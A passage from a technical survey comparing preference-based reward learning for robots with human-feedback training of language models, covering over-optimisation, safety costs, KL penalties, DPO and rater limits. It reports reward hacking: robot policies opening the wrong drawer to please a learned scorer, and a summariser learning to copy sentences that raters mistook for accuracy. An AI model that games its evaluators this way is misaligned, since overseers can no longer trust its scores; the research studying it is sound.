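*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. The Atari scores followed this pattern. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a related failure in robot control, where a vision-language model supplied the reward for assembling a nut. The predicted reward rose during training because the model often marked the task complete when it wasn't. The policy never succeeded, so its true success rate stayed at zero rather than falling.

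A rising success rate can also hide a learned fault. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in MuJoCo to open the middle of several drawers, using a reward from Robometer, the pretrained model that scores robot videos. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the policy opened the upper drawer and did not complete the task. They also trained policies with a reward based on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, and ran both kinds of policy on a Franka arm without further training. The table gives the percentage of attempts with each outcome.

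| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer, re-rendered scene | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Anyone who watched only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer's reward worked. Its accuracy looked good too. A randomly chosen success from the initial policy outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise. Against wrong-drawer attempts alone, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Such attempts made up about 17% of the failures, so the overall figure hid the weakness:

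$$0.17\times0.54+0.83\times0.91\approx0.85.$$

#### Predicting the failure before training

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula behind GRAPE's loss, solved for the policy instead of the reward. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ again sets how strongly the policy is held to its starting point. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt is assigned its group's average score and $\beta=0.5$, the formula gives 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer attempts. Both shares rise while the share of low-scoring failures falls, roughly as in the experiment.

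Researchers can use the formula before training to predict whether wrong-object failures will become more common. They run the initial policy, label the outcomes, and check whether these failures score above the average of the attempts they could replace. The prediction held in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues applied it, and in seven of them they made it before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, they predicted an increase in stacks of the wrong cube, which rose from 20% to 69%.

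Stronger optimisation can turn this into ordinary over-optimisation. One version of the drawer experiment restricted training to choosing among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen policy. One learning algorithm settled on the highest-scoring inputs. The policy then mostly tried the wrong drawer, and success fell in both runs.

The repair in the last row of the table works on the images after each attempt. The program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and sends them to Robometer for scoring. Opening the upper drawer then earns nothing. This needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that records every object's position, and such a simulator could often supply the task-completion reward directly. The repair also can't detect when a robot opens the correct drawer too roughly.

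### What a short clip hides

Force is hard to judge from video. A spoon pressed gently against a person's face can look the same as one pressed hard. In the itch-scratching task, the true reward set a limit on force. The program that supplied the labels could read the force from the simulator, but a human rater watching the robot would have had to guess it.

Raters can also easily overlook near-misses. An arm that passes a centimetre from someone's hand completes its task as well as one that keeps a safe distance, and a single camera may not show how close it came. The rater sees no collision but can't tell how likely one was. A clip may also end just before contact.

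Some faults develop too slowly to show up clearly in clips of one or two seconds. If a walking robot drifts sideways by a centimetre per second, few raters would notice the 1.5 cm it moves in a 1.5-second clip, but it will be 6 metres off course after ten minutes. Gearbox wear accumulates over thousands of movements, so it doesn't make any single clip look worse than another.

Rare events may never appear in the clips that raters compare. Someone who compares 700 pairs of 1.5-second clips watches at most 35 minutes of behaviour. If a fault occurs once in ten hours, randomly chosen clips have about a 6% chance of including it. Longer clips would help with drift, but raters would need more time for each answer.

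### Learning a safety limit separately

Some researchers therefore learn a separate measure of danger, called a cost, and train the policy to maximise reward while keeping the cost within a limit:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the limit. A common method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises that multiple while the policy exceeds the limit.

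Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn the cost from labels of which of two episodes is safer and labels of whether each episode is safe. The comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the cost, so the individual safety labels are needed to set the boundary between safe and unsafe at a predicted cost of zero.

Even a cost model that ranks and classifies every episode correctly can underestimate danger, because the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose the limit is 20, nine episodes cost 10 each, and one costs 120 because a first collision led to several more. The average is 21, just over the limit. A model that assigns 40 to the bad episode still ranks and labels all ten correctly, but its average is 13, well under the limit.

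PbCRL raises the predicted cost of unsafe episodes by replacing their usual loss, $-\ln\sigma(\hat C)$, with $-\ln\sigma(\hat C-\delta)$, where $\hat C$ is the predicted cost and $\delta$ is a margin. When $\hat C=1$, a margin of 1 increases the magnitude of the loss gradient from 0.27 to 0.50. During policy training, PbCRL adjusts $\delta$ so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share in newly labelled episodes.

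The table shows the true average cost of the trained policies on six simulated tasks, with five runs each. The first three tasks limit the robot's speed, and the other three require it to avoid obstacles.

| Task | Limit | Trained on true cost | Standard Bradley-Terry cost | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
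| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

Policies trained with the standard cost model exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, by as much as 35%. PbCRL kept the average cost within the limit on all six, usually with a modest loss of reward. The loss was larger on the pushing task, where its return was 3.20, compared with 4.77 for training on the true cost. When the cost model learned only from labels collected beforehand, the average cost on the goal task rose from 18.50 to 22.70, above the limit.

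Individual episodes can be unsafe even when the average is within the limit, and the button result varied by 5.65 between runs, more than its margin below the limit. PbCRL also assumes that the labels contain no errors. Separate safety labels may also be hard to get, because people's ordinary preferences mix safety with success. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) learns from these mixed preferences when the mixture is unknown.

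Labels for whole episodes can cover slow drift and chains of collisions that a short clip would cut off, but they don't identify the dangerous moment. *TraCeS* (2025) tries to locate it by learning how much each time step contributed to a violation. The person labelling the episode still has to recognise that a violation occurred, and recognising excessive force requires a sensor reading as well as a video.

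## How this differs from preference training of language models

The spinning Reacher arm and the misplaced spoon came from policies that had moved far from the behaviour their reward models were trained on. A language model can fail in the same way, but it can already write competently when preference training begins, and the training algorithm can keep it close to that starting point. Most of the differences between the two fields come from this initial competence or from the absence of physics in text.

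Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, three of the six people behind the 2017 robot experiments, helped apply the method to text two years later. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Christiano and Jan Leike, another member of the 2017 team, then worked on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

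### The KL penalty and the base policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the time anyone compares its answers, it has learned from a large body of text to write fluent sentences that fit the subject. This pretrained model is the base policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Ziegler and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

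$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours answers that the base policy would rarely give. If the base policy gives an answer once in a million attempts and the new policy gives it once in a hundred, the natural logarithm of the probability ratio is 9.2. The answer then loses 0.92 points of reward with $\beta=0.1$ and 4.6 with $\beta=0.5$.

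In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 over 24-token continuations, or a third of a unit per token. At that divergence, the policy typically made each token it chose about 1.4 times as likely as the base policy did. They adjusted $\beta$ automatically, by at most 2% per update, to keep the divergence near the target.

The penalty kept the policy's answers varied and within the range where the reward model was accurate. In the style tasks, raters judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty also had to keep it coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, a policy that maximised a sentiment score would have written nonsense.

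A MuJoCo policy usually starts with random weights, so keeping it close to its starting point isn't useful. If the base policy chose uniformly among all possible actions, the KL divergence from it would equal a constant minus the new policy's entropy. The KL penalty would then be equivalent to the entropy bonus that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, and that bonus can't keep a policy near good behaviour.

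A strong penalty would also prevent the robot from learning anything new. The best policy under the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores 1 point more than all the others and $\beta=0.1$, training makes it about 22,000 times as likely relative to them. An answer that the base policy gives once in a million attempts then appears about 2% of the time. Random torques almost never produce a backflip, so even a factor of 22,000 would leave it very rare.

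Robotics researchers therefore looked for other ways to handle a poor starting policy and a changing reward. PEBBLE has the robot explore before any human preferences are collected, then recalculates old rewards after each batch of preferences. REBEL regularises the reward model instead of the policy. Offline training is closest to the language-model approach because the recorded behaviour serves as a base policy.

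### One score per answer

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old state plus that token, so the effect of each action is known exactly. The reward is zero until a special token ends the answer, when the reward model scores the whole text. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) still uses this setup. Ouyang and colleagues instead treat text generation as a bandit problem, in which the policy makes a single decision. It receives a prompt, gives a complete answer and gets a score, and the episode ends.

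One score per answer is enough for a language model partly because the base policy already gets most tokens right and the rater has read the whole answer. In PEBBLE's walking experiments, by contrast, a clip covered only 50 of an episode's 1,000 steps, and the reward model had to score the rest without human judgments of them. A torque also has delayed effects, which depend on the robot's speed and its contact with the ground. If Hopper places its foot badly and falls half a second later, about 60 steps separate the mistake from the fall. The critic has to learn such connections from experience, which is easier with a reward at every step.

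Training on whole answers must still assign credit for the score to individual words. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) examined this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons of summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, raised the salary from $38,000 to $250,000, and changed the job from entry-level to management. For each token, they compared the trained model's probability with the base model's. The comparison singled out the two errors and hardly changed elsewhere. They present this as an encouraging illustration and call for larger tests.

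Two answers to the same prompt share a starting point, but two robot clips generally start from different states because Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the robot to an arbitrary state. A rater who compares a robot in full stride with one getting up from the floor is therefore partly judging where each clip began.

### Where direct preference optimisation relies on text

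Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it by taking the formula for the best policy under a given reward and solving it for the reward. The constant in GRAPE's version of this step is $\beta\ln Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ exactly requires summing a term for every possible answer. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{113}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens. But the two answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so $\beta\ln Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels.

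The 2024 paper repeats the derivation token by token, which shows what would go wrong with robot clips. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best return available from state $s$, with the KL penalty included. If each action has only one possible result, the rewards over $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_0)-V^*(s_T).$$

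Two answers to the same prompt have the same $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels when they are compared, and $V^*(s_T)$ is zero because nothing follows the end of an answer. The comparison then depends only on the policy's probabilities. Clips of a walking robot start in different states and stop in mid-movement, so both values remain in the comparison.

Suppose one clip shows a Walker that is already running and slows slightly. It earns 3 points, while the value of its state falls from 50 to 48. In the other clip, a fallen Walker gets up. It earns 1 point, and the value of its state rises from 10 to 20. A rater who adds up rewards prefers the first clip. But the sum of the logarithms is $3+48-50=1$ for the first clip and $1+20-10=11$ for the second, so the best policy favours the actions in the second. Direct preference optimisation on the rater's answer would therefore push the policy to make getting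 up less likely relative to slowing down.

Preferences can also reflect luck. If a robot pushes a ball the same way twice and it rolls into the goal only once, a rater will prefer the successful attempt even though both pushes were equally good. In practice the two pushes will differ slightly, and training will reinforce that difference although the success was due to luck. A MuJoCo simulation normally gives the same result for the same state and action, so this problem affects physical robots more.

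Contrastive preference learning avoids these problems by assuming that raters judge the quality of the actions rather than adding up rewards. GRAPE instead compares complete attempts that start from the same situation, which removes the first difference but not the effect of chance.

A language model produces one number for each token in its vocabulary, and Rafailov and colleagues also show in their 2024 paper that these numbers can serve as estimates of future return. This result depends on having a list of possible actions, and they note that it doesn't generally hold in continuous spaces. A robot policy typically outputs an average torque and a spread around it, so it has no separate number for every torque it could apply.

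### How many labels, and when

| Experiment | What raters judged | When the behaviour came from |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, each robot task | 700 pairs of clips | A quarter from the untrained policy, the rest during training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, each text style | 5,000 sets of four continuations | Before training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 sets of four summaries | Before and during training |
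| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers each | Mostly before reinforcement learning |

Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the InstructGPT rankings contain somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They therefore processed all the comparisons from each prompt together.

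The two fields differ less in labels per task than in total labels. InstructGPT's labels cover story-writing, questions, summaries and many other uses, whereas each robot figure is for one task. At 700 judgements per task, 33,000 would cover 47 robot tasks. Handling objects can also take as many labels as text does. PEBBLE used 50,000 scripted comparisons for the single task of sweeping an object into a hole.

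Unreliable raters don't obviously explain the higher numbers in text either. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Two people judging robot clips would agree about 78% of the time if each had the 12.8% error rate that Kompatscher and colleagues measured and their errors were independent. Ziegler and colleagues also tried using a program that scored how positive a text was as a simulated rater that never erred. The policy still needed 20,000 to 60,000 answers to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's score. Text probably requires more answers because the reward model has to interpret language, while Hopper's reward depends on a few physical quantities that the reward model receives as numbers.

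A capable base policy reduces the need to collect new labels during training but doesn't always remove it. An untrained robot can't show a rater good walking, so most of the useful comparisons have to wait until it improves. A language model can produce good and bad answers from the start, and the KL penalty keeps later answers similar to those raters have already seen. Collecting labels during training brought no benefit on the style tasks, but it helped with summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the policy trained with continuing labels 71% of the time, and the policy trained only on labels collected beforehand often wrote inaccurate summaries.

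### What raters need to know

The contractors who judged robots in 2017 needed one or two sentences of instruction and a few seconds per pair of clips. Ouyang and colleagues chose about 40 contractors with a screening test, trained them, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These contractors had to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted, and whether an answer was truthful or could cause harm. Reading also takes longer than watching a short clip. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four answers at a time so that they had to read each prompt only once.

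Raters watching a video of a robot may not be able to tell how hard its gripper is pressing, and raters reading text may miss a false sentence because it can look just like a true one. Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but gave no instruction about copying. Some raters apparently treated copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy, and the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by people. The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp its object exploited a similar shortcut in the raters' judgement.

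### Scoring the finished policy

A chatbot has no hidden reward like the one in most simulated robot tasks, so Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly by how often people preferred its answers. Raters chose the largest InstructGPT model over the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

If the same people provide the training labels and the final scores, a policy that exploits their habits will score well. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous". Ouyang and colleagues therefore also hired raters who had produced no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training raters. Reward models trained on some of the raters predicted the others' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. This is evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of a few people, but new raters can still miss the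 same errors as the old ones.

The contrast depends more on benchmarks than on robots. Physical robots have no hidden reward either, while some text tasks have an objective score. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems and labelled the attempts by checking the final answer. The answer checker does the same job as a scripted teacher and has a similar weakness, because it accepts a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

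### Robots that begin with a base policy

Many robots now start with a competent policy from a pretrained vision-language-action model, and their training has begun to resemble that of language models. Researchers can collect attempts from this base policy, label them in a batch and fine-tune the policy while keeping it close to the original. GRAPE and the later work on progress along demonstrations both do this.

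The base policy also limits what fine-tuning can achieve. If the policy never succeeds at a task, as with the moka pots in Luu and colleagues' tests, training on its own behaviour gives it little to learn from. It still needs exploration to learn skills it lacks.

Training can damage abilities the base policy already has. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on some public language tests, and Ouyang and colleagues largely fixed this by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues saw a similar loss when they fine-tuned the peeling robot's whole policy. Hejna and colleagues found that starting from imitation helped contrastive preference learning on some Meta-World tasks and hurt it on others.

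The KL penalty is harder to use with continuous actions. Suppose a policy chooses a hand position from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and training moves the centre of the curve by $\delta$. The divergence is $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$. A shift of 1 cm gives a divergence of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1 cm, but 50 if it is 1 mm. The penalty for the same movement can therefore be negligible at one moment and prohibitive at another, depending on how precise the base policy is.

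Hejna and colleagues tried the usual language-model method, proximal policy optimization with a KL penalty, on Meta-World. Even with 3.84 million extra steps of experience, it did not consistently beat contrastive preference learning, and its results depended heavily on $\beta$. They suggest that tuning was harder because the KL divergence is unstable for continuous actions and robot episodes are long.

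### Language models that act over many steps

Some language models now also work in settings more like a robot's. An agent that searches a website or runs code takes an action, receives a response from outside, and then acts again. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset of multi-step preferences for language models. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes several methods that train on whole conversations.

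Xiong and colleagues let a model write code and read the output before continuing. Their main change to the loss was to exclude the code interpreter's tokens, because the policy had not chosen them. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 77.5% to 83.9% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 46.1% to 51.2% on a harder set. This setting is still closer to text generation than to robotics, because a calculation gives the same result each time. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out that the next state remains fully determined if the tool adds no randomness.

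A changing website is less predictable than text the model writes itself. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) covers simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks described in text. Over several turns, the normalising term $Z$ depends on each state the agent reaches and no longer cancels. The paper replaces the KL penalty on actions with one on how often the policy visits each state-action pair, which makes $Z$ a single constant.

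That constant still counts once per step, so it cancels only if both attempts are equally long, just as a constant shift in a robot's reward does. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each attempt's total by a measure of its length. The resulting loss gives step $t$ of an attempt with $T$ steps the weight

$$\phi(t,T)=\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

With five steps and $\gamma=0.9$, the first action has about six times the weight of the last. Shi and colleagues concede that no loss of this kind can optimise the original goal exactly in every changing environment, but they consider theirs a good approximation.

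*ArCHer* (2024) reintroduces the critic and trains at two levels. The higher level uses rewards from the environment to estimate the value of each complete message, and the lower level trains the policy to write that message token by token. As in robotics, the higher level has to connect an early action to a later result, though usually over far fewer steps than the 1,000 in a walking episode.

### Differences that come from physics

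Better base policies don't make a physical robot faster or its surroundings more predictable. Ziegler and colleagues trained each text policy on two million prompts and answers. At ten seconds per attempt, a robot arm would need 231 days of continuous operation to make two million attempts. Several robots can share the work, but each needs its own hardware and workspace.

Restarting is also much easier with text. A language model can easily write nine answers to the same prompt. A simulator can save and restore a robot's state, but on a physical robot someone has to put every object back, and the positions will differ slightly each time. Direct preference optimisation needs comparisons from an identical start, which are routine for text but only approximate on a physical robot.

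Language agents lose some of this advantage outside a test environment, where they may send a message or make a purchase that they can't reverse. During training, though, developers can often restore a saved copy of the files or the website before the next attempt. If a robot drops and breaks a cup during training, someone has to replace it, and a robot that presses too hard can injure a person.
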